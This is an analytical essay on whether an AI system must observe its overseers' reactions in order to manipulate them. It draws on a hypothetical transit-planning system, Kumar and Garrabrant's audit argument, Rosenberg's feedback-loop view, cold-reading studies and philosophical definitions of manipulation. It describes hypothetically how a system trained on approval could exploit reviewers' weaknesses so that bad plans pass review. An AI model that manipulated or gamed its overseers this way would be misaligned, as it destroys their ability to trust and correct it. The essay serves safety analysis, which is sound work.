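# Does manipulating a person require observing their responses? Interaction feedback, general knowledge of people, and AI systems kept from watching their overseers

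## The argument that general knowledge of people is harmless without observation

Developers confine restricted-domain AI systems to one kind of work, such as planning bus routes, predicting the shapes of proteins or proving theorems. These systems appeal partly for safety reasons, since a system that knows only its own subject should have little skill at deceiving or steering people. But people describe even narrow tasks in ordinary language. Nobody can define a "safe" and "comfortable" bus network without saying a good deal about people, so a system must know some of this to understand a city council's request for one.

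Researchers disagree about how dangerous general knowledge of people is. One hopeful view is that it is not enough to manipulate a particular person. A system would also have to watch how that person responds and adjust to it, and its developers can prevent it from watching.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to design its transit network, and an engineer reviews each plan before anyone builds it. This example is adapted slightly from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant. The engineer is an overseer, meaning a person who sets a system's task, judges its output or can stop it. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement", and supervisors who are short of time can reward behaviour that only looks good. The system's task vocabulary is the set of words and concepts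 used in its instructions, such as "safe", "comfortable" and "a plan the council will approve".

A generic human concept is knowledge about people in general, such as what comfort is or that people trust confident statements. A model of a particular person is information that distinguishes one individual's beliefs, wants or weaknesses from other people's, such as that this engineer skims appendices or is still upset about a tram line that ran over budget. The distinction is older than modern AI. In *Users are individuals*, Rich (1983) observed that software designers had traditionally worked from a model of a "canonical (or typical) user", and argued that users often differ too much for one model to fit them all.

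The line between general knowledge of people and observation of an individual is not sharp. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, proposed combining them in a program that takes a few facts about a user, matches them to a stereotype and assumes the rest. The survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024) describes this as the first attempt to tell one user apart from others. *ChatPlanner* (2026) takes a similar approach in transit software, using a language model to read one traveller's request and predict scores for that traveller's preferences.

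### Kumar and Garrabrant's worries

Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities across most fields of thought), but their arguments also apply to a capable system with a single job. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving a plan that looks good in the time available. They use "human model" to mean a model of these procedures, such as a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a description of an outcome.

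The worry that Kumar and Garrabrant discuss at most length is about audits. In their example, developers test the transit-planning system in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, using data from an invented city and then from stranger invented cities. The plans look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the developers should now trust the system with the real city depends on how it arrived at plans that people approve of. If it did so without modelling people, their approval is good evidence of the plans' quality. If it had a model of human approval, its plans may match what people approve of rather than what is good wherever the two differ.

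The point is one about conditional probability, and Bayes' rule gives its form:

P(good | approved) = P(approved | good) × P(good) / P(approved)

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the system's plans are good, and that the engineer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If the system has information about what reviewers tend to check, and 80% of its bad plans pass as a result, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. The engineer is as careful as before, but approval now gives the city almost no information about whether a plan is good.

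Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as one of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An audit becomes less independent as the system's outputs share more information with the judgement used to audit them. They compare this to a student preparing from past tests instead of from the material. They concede that leaving out human models would not remove the problem, because developers who reject odd-looking plans and repair the system still select, though more weakly, for plans that fool them.

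Their other main worry is about bugs. Developers who intend one design may build a slightly different one by mistake, so they should want all similar designs to be safe too. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. A good psychological model of people helps a system to infer what mistakes they might make, what loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to what it does. On this view, a small bug could lead a system that predicts people well to start exploiting them.

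A commenter on the post replied that this sounded like magical thinking. The commenter described a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can stop wasting time on the others, and asked whether anyone would advise against the project because the model is too close in design space to one that attempts the perfect crime.

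The commenter is right that knowing about people is not sufficient for manipulating them. Manipulation also requires an objective that other people's errors would serve and some search for actions that cause those errors, whereas a crime predictor does nothing with its predictions. The transit system is a harder case than the police model because it already searches through plans, and if its developers score it on approval, the engineer's errors do serve its objective. Garrabrant later recast the "closeness" to mean that someone inspecting a system's internals would have difficulty telling legitimate modelling from manipulation, a difficulty that a small statistical model hardly raises. How much more manipulation requires is still open, and one proposal is that it requires observing people's responses.

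### Why people are hard to leave out

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research towards systems that know nothing about people, which might seem the safest course. But they admit that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal a little about the human motives behind them. A transit network is hard to specify without modelling people because it is built for them to use, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever set it.

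A working system shows how small the leak can be. Poudel, Swaminathan and Li (2026), in *AlphaTransit*, trained a program to lay out 16 bus routes for the city of Bloomington. A traffic simulator runs each finished network, and the program receives a score:

60 × coverage + 45 × share of trips carried − 20 × waiting − 10 × riding − 10 × route overlap − 2 × buses per route + 12 × bus utilization

The waiting term is the average wait in minutes divided by 30, and the riding term is the average time on board in minutes divided by 40. Neither term can exceed 1. Passengers appear in the formula only as numbers of trips and average minutes, but the weights imply something about what they care about. The penalty for a minute of waiting is 20/30, or 0.67 points, and the penalty for a minute of riding is 10/40, or 0.25, so the formula treats waiting as about 2.7 times as bad as riding. Poudel and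 colleagues chose the weights to balance the interests of passengers and operators, and they note that planners with other goals can set other weights. The formula therefore includes a judgement about what matters to passengers, though it is hard to see how that judgement could help a program fool an engineer.

Writing such a formula takes an expert, but systems increasingly do it for the user. Lee, Kim and Sohn (2026), in *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer*, let a planner with no modelling skills ask in plain words for less congestion within a limited budget, for example. A language model turns the request into an objective, a set of constraints, the available resources and the current state of the network, then calls on conventional planning software for the calculations. The task vocabulary here is ordinary language, and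 the model that interprets it was trained on a great deal of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant identify this kind of training as more likely to produce human models than training in an artificial virtual world. Strictly limiting what a system may do does not remove the need for shared concepts. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes an "Engineer AI" that can only create engineering devices, such as computer programs, but still needs common ground with its user to discuss what the device should do.

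Another commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post gave a general reason why this keeps happening. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours a system might adopt, so twenty bits narrow it to about one in a million. The most useful systems will be those that receive the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system that has a good idea of what people want understands people well, whether or not anyone set out to give it a model of them. If that is right, a system kept ignorant of people will be less useful, and the loss will grow with the difficulty of the task.

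Kumar and Garrabrant saw little room for compromise. They argued that developers should model humans very well to the extent that doing so is a good idea, and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a middle course. The "genie" is an advanced AI that is allowed to represent minds only through an approved class of simple models. It might have a somewhat richer model of its programmers' intentions, but not one good enough to manipulate them. This restriction would be hard to enforce. The article lists several requirements, including a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model a human, even when it is modelling something that humans have partly affected, such as nearly anything in a city.

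Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in a comment on the article that the idea was worth much attention. He wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of efficacy for safety. He also did not think the restriction made the problem much easier, because a system that is under control until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up in some other way. The objection about efficacy is weaker against a milder restriction, but the objection about the underlying fault applies to any scheme of this type, because withholding a capability does not fix whatever is wrong with the system's objective.

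### The argument in four premises

The hope about observation moves the restriction from what a system may think about to what it may see. The transit system can have as rich a notion of comfort or approval as its task demands, as long as it does not get to watch the engineer. Written out in steps, the argument is this:

- Premise 1: The task vocabulary supplies only generic human concepts.
- Premise 2: Influence strong enough to defeat an overseer's judgement needs facts about that particular overseer.
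- Premise 3: A system can obtain those facts only by observing the overseer's responses at run time, that is, while people are using the finished system (as opposed to while developers are training it).
- Premise 4: Developers can restrict that observation while the system stays useful.
- Conclusion: Restricting observation neutralizes the human knowledge in the task vocabulary.

In the transit case, the system has learned that people trust confident statements, but it has no information that this engineer distrusts ridership forecasts and never checks the transfer times. After it submits a plan, it isn't told how the engineer reacted, so it never learns which presentation would get a weak plan approved.

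The conclusion concerns only influence on overseers. It offers no protection against other failures, such as the accident that Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate with a reversed sign, where a system works against the preferences it was supposed to serve and does harm without deceiving anyone.

Premise 1 is open to doubt, because a language model that has read about comfort has also read about engineers, and may have read things that this engineer wrote. It is still worth granting for the sake of argument, because if a system with only generic concepts can defeat an overseer's judgement without observing the overseer, then a system that knows more certainly can too, and the restriction fails in both cases. Granting the premise also separates the question of what knowledge comes with the words of a task from the question of what watching a person adds.

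Premise 2 conflicts with the worry about audits, which doesn't require the system to distinguish this engineer from any other. A model of what reviewers in general approve would be enough to produce the fall from 82% to 53%. A defender of Premise 2 can answer that a trained reviewer has learned to catch the common tricks, so any that still work must exploit that individual's particular weaknesses. Philosophical accounts of manipulation are relevant here because some may define it as involving a response to the individual. The mathematics of how much an influencer gains by observing is also relevant, as are experiments that compare a plan fixed in advance with one that adapts to each person, or a fixed message with a conversation. If the fixed versions do nearly as well, Premise 2 is hard to defend. However, most people in these experiments are not experts reviewing work in their own field,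 and an engineer with a checklist may be harder to influence than they are.

The evidence relevant to Premise 3 concerns other ways a system could learn the same facts. It could draw on the engineer's job title, record of past decisions and perhaps some published reports. The request itself may also reveal something, as the traveller's request does in *ChatPlanner*. Rich's stereotypes were a method for inferring a lot about a person from very little information. Human ratings that developers collect during training are another source, though only before run time begins.

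Premise 4 depends partly on how well a system can perform without observing its overseers' reactions, and transit design offers some encouragement. Poudel and Li (2025), in *Learning to Design City-scale Transit Routes*, trained a forerunner of AlphaTransit on feedback from the layout of the routes and from a traffic simulator, without any overseer's reactions. In simulations where everyone travels by bus, its networks achieved service rates 25.6% higher than Bloomington's actual routes, with average waits 30.9% shorter. But success at that task can be measured with a formula. Lee and colleagues describe planning from plain-language requests as an interactive process between person and machine, which makes it harder to decide what the system should be kept from observing. If an engineer sends a plan back because riders in the eastern suburbs wait too long, the system gets a correction it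 needs, but also information about what this engineer notices.

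## What counts as interaction feedback

When the transit engineer sends a plan back with a complaint about the eastern suburbs, that response counts as interaction feedback only if the system uses it to choose its next output. A fact about the engineer that the system had from the start does not count.

The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system towards a goal. Teaching material from Caltech defines two systems as closed loop when they influence each other in a cycle, and as open loop when something breaks the cycle. A thermostat is closed loop because it measures the house's temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. A timer that runs the heating for two hours every morning is open loop. Two hours might warm the house from 15 to 20 degrees on an average day but only to 17 on a very cold one, and the timer would switch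 the heating off either way.

A charity that mails the same appeal to ten thousand households is persuading in open loop, because it doesn't adjust the appeal to anyone's response. A fundraiser at the door closes the loop when she hears "I already give to the hospital" and starts talking about what the charity does for hospital patients.

Feedback helps a controller only to the extent that the thing being steered is unpredictable. If every day were the same, a well-set timer would heat a house as well as a thermostat. The controller also has to know how to respond to a reading. This is easy for a thermostat, because more heat always makes the house warmer. A persuader who sees a frown has to work out what it means and which argument might remove it, and that mostly takes general knowledge about people. So the generic human concepts in a system's task vocabulary would help it exploit feedback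 if it got any.

### Rosenberg's case against closing the loop

The clearest advocate of the view that the loop is the special danger is Louis Rosenberg, a virtual reality pioneer and the chief scientist of the company Unanimous AI. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, describes a system that manipulates a user in four steps:

1. Influence the user.
2. Sense the user's reaction.
3. Adjust the tactics to make them more persuasive.
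4. Repeat.

Rosenberg remarks that people usually just call this a conversation, and compares it to the thermostat. In this comparison, the user is the house and the conversational agent is the thermostat. The thermometer is the user's words, and perhaps a microphone and webcam that pick up tone of voice and facial expressions. The target temperature is whatever a corporate sponsor or a government wants the user to believe or do.

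Rosenberg compares influence campaigns on social media to buckshot fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles" that adapt to each target. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with a salesperson, who does better by talking to customers and learning their reservations than by handing them a brochure.

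Rosenberg proposes banning platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes. His first example was a bar on tracking emotional reactions through voices and faces. That would leave much of the loop intact, because a text-only chatbot can still read and answer a user's objections. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, Rosenberg asks for a ban that covers verbal reactions too. *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind* (Rosenberg, 2026) proposes that agents should not form closed loops to talk users into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with. It would also limit the help users can ask for to medical, health and educational uses that they opt into. This would presumably still allow an agent to help a smoker who wants to quit by adapting to each new excuse.

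These rules depend on the loop's purpose. A regulator might determine an advertising platform's purpose from its contracts with sponsors, but the transit system has no sponsor. When the system revises a plan after a complaint, it may be fixing the plan or making it more likely to be approved. If its developers score it on approval, the same revision may do both.

Rosenberg argues mostly from the analogy with control systems and from what AI can sense, such as facial expressions too brief for people to notice. Rosenberg's *Conversational Agents* cites an experiment in which people who debated a GPT-4 given personal information about them in advance had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated other humans. Without that information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting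 to a person's responses, because human debaters can do this too.

Part of the business that Rosenberg warned about in 2023 now exists. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) looked at nine companies and judged that seven were confirmed or likely to be showing advertisements inside AI chats, using chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. These companies don't necessarily run Rosenberg's loop, since a company can put an advertisement in a chat without adjusting it to anything the user says next.

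### Loops without conversation

A feedback loop does not need an exchange of words. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) starts from the idea of a nudge, a way of arranging choices that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or changing their incentives much. For example, a cafeteria might put the fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

Yeung contrasts a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. Drivers can ignore either, but the speed hump is the same for everyone, including ambulance drivers, whereas a driver who ignores a suggested turn in Google Maps gets a new route based on the car's new position and current traffic. Yeung calls this kind of continuously updated nudge a hypernudge. Facebook's News Feed is another example. According to figures Yeung cites, the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined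 what people saw. People who clicked on more photos were shown more photos.

In Yeung's account, the software adjusts what a person sees in response to that person's own behaviour and to trends across the whole population. It also sends data to the company, which can store and reuse them. Only the adjustment to the person's own behaviour is interaction feedback from that person. Population trends can improve a nudge for someone the software has never observed.

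Yeung's account implies that banning the transit office's system from chatting with the engineer would not be enough to prevent interaction feedback. Suppose the system displays five candidate plans, records which one the engineer opens first and how long it stays on the screen, and uses this to arrange the next five. The system is then adapting to the engineer's responses, even if the engineer never types a word.

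### A ladder from no information to repeated adjustment

The word "feedback" is often used loosely for several different advantages. An influencer may have facts about a person beforehand, see one response, adjust to it, or keep adjusting. They can be arranged as a ladder:

| What the influencer has or does | Everyday example | Transit example |
|---|---|---|
| No facts about the individual | A form letter | A report that would suit any reviewer |
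| Facts in advance | A personalized letter | A report for an engineer who skims appendices |
| Sees one response | Reading the answer to a letter | The system receives the engineer's objection |
| Adjusts to that response | A single reply | A new report that answers the objection |
| Keeps observing and adjusting | A long conversation | Many rounds of comments and revisions |

Seeing a person's response does not affect that person until the influencer acts on it, so the feedback loop closes only when the influencer replies to it at least once. A personalized letter is still open loop, however much its author knows about the recipient.

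Rosenberg's heat-seeking missile combines several of these advantages. In one example, an agent spreads misinformation about a political candidate. It uses personal data it already holds to choose a casual style and emotional arguments for one user, and formal language and logical arguments for another. Then it adapts to what the user says. A ban on closing the loop would stop the agent from adapting, but not from choosing a style for each user. It would also allow some of the personalized advertising that Rosenberg expects in augmented reality. For example, a sports fan might see a virtual passer-by in the jersey of their favourite team, advertising a bar a few blocks ahead. An advertiser could do that from a profile, without observing any reaction.

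Whether information counts as a fact known in advance or as feedback also depends on the period considered. Suppose the engineer rejects a plan in March and the system keeps a record of the reason. When it writes a report in June, it has that reason in advance, as the writer of a personalized letter would. But over the whole year, the system is adapting to the engineer's responses, as it would in a slow conversation. Restricting observation therefore means limiting what a system may remember as well as what it may see. Rosenberg's *Conversational Agents* suggests a similar restriction, a possible ban on storing data about how individual users respond to different persuasive tactics.

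A rule that covered only stored data would have the opposite gap, because it could limit the facts an influencer has in advance but still miss adjustment within a single conversation. Kopp points out that traditional privacy protections deal with stored records, while some advertising systems now infer something about a user in the moment, act on it and discard it.

Another remedy would limit AI models' general knowledge of people. *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Skladany, 2025) proposes keeping certain data out of training sets so that models do not learn about human weaknesses. If that worked, it would make even a form letter less influential, which Rosenberg's ban would not do. The choice between these remedies depends largely on how much influence is possible without any information about the individual.

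### Cold reading

Fortune tellers have long worked at all of these levels. In a cold reading, the reader persuades a stranger, often called the sitter, that the reader knows all about the sitter's personality and problems. The reader does this partly by making statements that are true of nearly everyone.

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, tested how well such statements work on their own. The 39 students in Forer's introductory psychology class filled in a questionnaire about hobbies, personal characteristics and secret hopes. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

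The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. The students thought the sketch was personal, but Forer had given them all the same one, using no information about any individual except a name and without seeing anyone's reaction.

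The students also trusted the questionnaire that had supposedly produced the sketch. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5, and these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. An overseer could make a similar mistake by trusting a planning system because its summaries sound right.

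Unlike an engineer reviewing a plan, though, the students lost nothing by believing what they read, and it came from their own lecturer.

Later experiments suggest that the appearance of personal attention can matter more than actual attention. Hyman (1977), in *Cold Reading*, describes studies in which people who were told that a stock sketch was generally true of everyone rated it between 3 and 4 out of 5. Those who were told that it was written "for you, personally" rated it about 4.5, although it contained no more information about them.

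Hyman also describes a 1955 study by Sundberg in which two experienced psychologists wrote a sketch of each of 44 students from the results of a standard personality test. Each student then chose between the genuine sketch and a fake one, and 26 said the fake described them better. That majority is small enough to be chance, but expert knowledge of each student gave the genuine sketches no visible advantage.

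A skilled cold reader goes further by watching the sitter. Hyman, who read palms as a teenager, explains that the reader begins with a rough guess based on clothes, posture and speech, and then mentions general types of problem, such as love, money or health. The sitter's eye movements, pupils and other small reactions show the reader which type to pursue. In a technique called fishing, the reader phrases statements as questions, waits for the sitter to fill in the details and later presents those details as insights. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did about 75% of the talking but afterwards insisted that she had not said a word.

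The Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading* arranges these techniques in a hierarchy much like the ladder above. Stock statements need no contact with the sitter. In "pigeon-holing", the reader chooses more specific statements based on the sitter's age, sex and appearance. At the next levels, the reader uses the sitter's non-verbal and verbal reactions. Each reaction can guide the reader to something more specific, and sitters tend to remember only where the reading ended up. Readers can also research a sitter beforehand, which the encyclopedia calls "hot reading" and says social media has made much easier. This research can produce details as specific as those gained from reactions.

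So the sitter can feel understood, and much of the trust in the reader can exist, before the reader has seen any reaction. The reader usually doesn't yet know the sitter's particular problem, though the sitter's appearance sometimes reveals it. Hyman retells a magician's story from the 1930s about a young woman with a wedding band, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader concluded that she was a widow without money who now worked on her feet, and that she felt guilty about wanting to accept a new proposal of marriage. This is only an anecdote, and people presumably repeated it because the guess was right.

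Even a two-way exchange does not always involve a feedback loop. Hyman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people explained a serious personal problem to a "counsellor" in the next room and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The counsellor's answers came from a table of random numbers, but the typical participant was still sure that the counsellor understood the problem and was giving sound advice. The participants did the adjusting themselves by finding a meaning in each answer, so a conversation can be persuasive for reasons unrelated to the persuader's use of feedback.

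Hyman believes that watching the sitter generally works better than reciting stock statements, but doesn't measure how much better. Accuracy ratings would measure this poorly, because Forer's average of 4.26 out of 5 leaves little room for improvement. A better test would be whether the reader can identify the sitter's actual problem or get the sitter to make a significant sacrifice.

When a manipulator tells everyone the same thing, people can discover the trick by comparing notes. Forer prevented this by seating the students two seats apart so that they could not see one another's sketches. Once he had their ratings, he read the first statement aloud and asked who had found something similar on their own sheet. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing. A cold reader's clients would have a harder time discovering the trick this way, because each of them would have heard something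 different.

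## Whether manipulation by definition requires a loop

Forer misled 39 students about themselves without watching any of them react. Anyone who thinks that manipulation means adapting to a person could call this a mere trick. By that definition, an AI system that cannot watch its overseers could not manipulate them. This would not help the transit office much, since a bad plan is just as bad if it gets through by a trick instead. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation are still worth checking, because they try to identify what is wrong with certain kinds of influence, and each implies something about what the influencer has to know.

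### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle substantially revised in 2026, begins with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do X instead of Y. Giving her reasons has failed, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten other tactics, such as exaggerating the advantages of X, making Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, heightening a fear she has about Y, nagging her, or threatening to sulk. Irving could use most of these in a single letter, and he could nag her through a series of letters written in advance.

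Most accounts of what these tactics have in common fall roughly into three groups. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal advertisement would be a clear case if such advertisements worked as well as people imagine, and a cinema could show one without knowing how anybody reacted. This definition is very strict, because none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's ability to deliberate. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation interferes with how well people respond to their reasons. That doesn't require the manipulator to observe anything either.

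On the second type of account, manipulation is trickery. Deception gives people false beliefs, and manipulation can also give them other faulty states, such as an emotion that doesn't suit the situation or too much attention to something irrelevant. A poster can do all of this without its maker observing anyone's response.

The third type of account, which treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, comes closest to requiring a loop. Irving's threat to sulk if Tonya does Y works only if she expects him to find out what she did. But that expectation can influence her whether or not he ever checks. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who describe manipulative pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. Still, an AI system that never learns what happened to its plans would struggle to punish an engineer for rejecting one, so restricting observation might remove some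 kinds of pressure.

Other philosophers doubt that any definition covers all of these cases. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen thinks that instances of manipulation only resemble one another to varying degrees, and that calling something manipulation involves the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. Allen Wood similarly compares a manipulator to a driver steering a car. These images suggest a loop, because a driver watches the road and keeps correcting. Cohen's list of typical features includes a lack of transparency, getting into the target's head and exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, but not correction. The idea that manipulation needs a loop may come more from the imagery than from the accounts themselves.

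### Hidden influence and indifferent influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. For example, they argue that graphic health warnings on cigarette packets are not manipulative, because most smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly bribed officials to introduce them, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated. In this imagined case, every packet carries the same picture, so the manipulation isn't adjusted to individual smokers' responses.

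Susser and colleagues say that manipulative practices are typically hidden, exploit vulnerabilities and are targeted. Strictly speaking, only hiddenness is necessary. Many of the vulnerabilities are widespread, predictable biases, such as giving too much weight to evidence that is easy to recall. A system could exploit these using only general knowledge of people.

They also treat manipulation as a "success concept", meaning that an attempt counts only if it affects the person's decision. The person therefore has to respond, but the manipulator doesn't have to see the response, just as a liar can deceive someone and never find out.

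In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. One of his counterexamples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York. Over a weekend, he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may fully understand what he is doing. Susser and colleagues argue that in such cases, someone who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for bad reasons but still makes the decision.

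In Klenk's own definition, a person acts manipulatively when they:

- use some method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and
- disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so.

Manipulators may know that good reasons exist, but their influence is manipulative because they would have chosen the same method even if it revealed none of those reasons. Klenk first called this "careless influence". He now calls it the indifference view because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" made manipulators sound lazy, when many scheme with great care.

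On Klenk's definition, whether an action is manipulative depends on how its method was chosen, so an action can be manipulative before there is any response to observe. This is a problem for anyone hoping to prevent manipulation by restricting what a system observes. If developers train the transit system to win approval, and it chooses how to present a plan solely by what gets approved, its reports may reveal good reasons only by accident. The definition would then plausibly cover even its first report to the engineer.

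### Machines without intentions

Klenk, like Susser and colleagues, describes manipulators as having aims, and it is debatable whether software has any. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, an essay by Jessica Pepp and co-authors, defends an "intention-free" approach on which an algorithm can manipulate people even if it has no aims. A simple version would count as manipulation any direct influence on someone's desires that bypasses their rational decision-making. The essay gives a counterexample in which someone's influence suddenly fills a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a past relationship, but that person has not manipulated him. Pepp and co-authors are optimistic that they can revise the approach to exclude Daniel's case while still allowing that algorithms can manipulate people.

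A company may keep a feature of its algorithm because of its effect on users, whereas the person who affected Daniel presumably wasn't behaving that way because of its effect on him. This difference might matter. If it separates manipulation from other kinds of influence, feedback would be part of manipulation by machines. But the company would be getting that feedback from earlier users, so the app could still manipulate someone opening it for the first time.

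Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, also focus on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They do not settle on a single definition. Instead, they describe four axes along which definitions vary:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
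- **Covertness:** how unaware a person is of the way in which the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves the person worse off, which they note is hard to judge without taking sides on contested values.

Covertness depends on what the person knows, and harm depends on what happens to them, so neither requires the system to observe anything. An incentive comes from training, so it can exist before anyone uses the finished system.

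It is less clear whether intent requires a loop. Carroll and colleagues discuss a test, proposed by Henry Ashton and inspired by criminal law, on which a system intends a result only if it can observe when the result occurs. The system must also have had alternatives, foreseen the result and stood to benefit from it. The observation condition seems too strict for people. Someone who posts a poisoned cake and flees the country intends a death they may never hear about. Even if the condition is right for machines, a system could meet it without using what it observes to choose its next action.

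Another test they discuss comes from Kenton and others, who describe agents roughly as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. For example, investigators could check whether the transit system's reports become less confident when confident statements no longer persuade reviewers. But the system could pass this test without adapting to the engineer who reads the report. It could change between two rounds of training, or its developers could tell it that reviewers had become more sceptical.

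The European Union's AI Act does not appear to require a loop either. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The provision does not mention feedback or observing anyone's responses, and it covers influence on groups as well as individuals.

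### Four hard cases

A propaganda leaflet reaches thousands of people whom its author will never meet. Klenk borrows an example from the philosophers Krstić and Saville. In the Second World War, Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The propagandists knew that these soldiers would not believe the promise. They hoped that white soldiers would not realize this, or would at least suspect other white soldiers of racism, and that the units would stop trusting each other. In the example, the Americans withdrew the African American units. Klenk thinks this was manipulation even though the Americans were not deceived and could see what the propaganda was for. The plan depended on a prediction about how groups of soldiers would think about one another, and the propagandists did not need to adjust it to anyone's reply.

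A misleading default works with even less contact. Suppose a pension form has the provider's most expensive fund already selected and labels it "standard". Many people will leave it alone because changing it takes effort and they assume a standard option is sensible. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the default on organ-donor forms greatly increased registrations. Not every default is manipulative. For Susser and colleagues, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. The pension form plausibly does both, even though it is the same for everyone and never changes.

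The third case involves detailed knowledge of one person. A dying man knows that his friend still feels guilty about an unpaid loan. He wants the friend to put money into his brother's failing shop, so he writes a warm letter that mentions the loan in passing and leaves it with a lawyer. The friend reads it after the funeral and invests his savings. Susser and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone wins an argument with their partner by subtly mentioning an unrelated matter that the partner feels guilty about. The letter is manipulative on nearly any account. It exploits a vulnerability by producing guilt that has nothing to do with the merits of the shop, and it gives the friend no reason to invest. But the writer is dead by the time his friend reads it, so he cannot observe the response or adjust to it.

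The dying man may have learned about the guilt by watching his friend over many years. That would still have given him facts in advance, the kind the writer of any personalized letter has, and a mutual friend could have told him the same thing.

These cases suggest that manipulation doesn't need a loop. A loop is also not enough to make influence manipulative. A car salesperson might ask what a customer needs, hear about two large dogs and a long commute, and suggest an estate car. When the customer asks about fuel, the salesperson admits that this model uses a lot and shows them another. The salesperson adjusts to every response, but each adjustment helps the customer see their own reasons more clearly. Klenk describes another car salesperson, who tries to sell a more expensive car by asking the buyer to imagine what colleagues would think. That salesperson could use the same line on every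 customer.

Honest influence often needs feedback to work. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system for ordering a student's maths exercises is supposed to change what the student believes, and would be useless if it did not.

Susser and colleagues' discussion of Uber contains a real example of the same contrast. Uber showed drivers "heat maps" that mixed current demand with predictions. Susser and colleagues consider these clearly manipulative, although a misleading map does not have to respond to the individual driver. Uber also sent messages to drivers who tried to log out, telling them, for instance, that they were $10 away from making $330. These messages respond to something the driver has just done, but Susser and colleagues judge that they are not manipulative, because they are neither hidden nor significantly targeted.

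### Three meanings of "targeted"

If definitions give so little support to the loop view, part of its appeal may come from the word "targeted". Susser and colleagues write that manipulation is usually targeted, and it is easy to hear this as a claim about feedback. But the word has at least three meanings:

- **Aimed at a kind of person.** Klenk imagines a woman who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, and begins to doubt her decision not to have children. An advertiser could produce this effect by showing the same advertisements to every woman of her age.
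- **Fitted to an individual.** The dying man's letter would mean little to anyone except his friend.
- **Adjusted to responses.** The honest salesperson changes the recommendation as the customer talks.

Premise 2 of the argument about observation concerns influence fitted to an individual, and Premise 3 connects such influence to the individual's responses. The argument needs both premises because it must show that strong influence on overseers either consists of adjusting to their responses or depends on facts that only their responses reveal.

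Showing that manipulation is "targeted" in some looser sense would not be enough. A report written for busy transit engineers is targeted at a kind of person, but a system could write it from general knowledge and a job title. The letter casts doubt on Premise 3 because it is as personal as influence can be, yet its writer could have learned the crucial fact from someone else.

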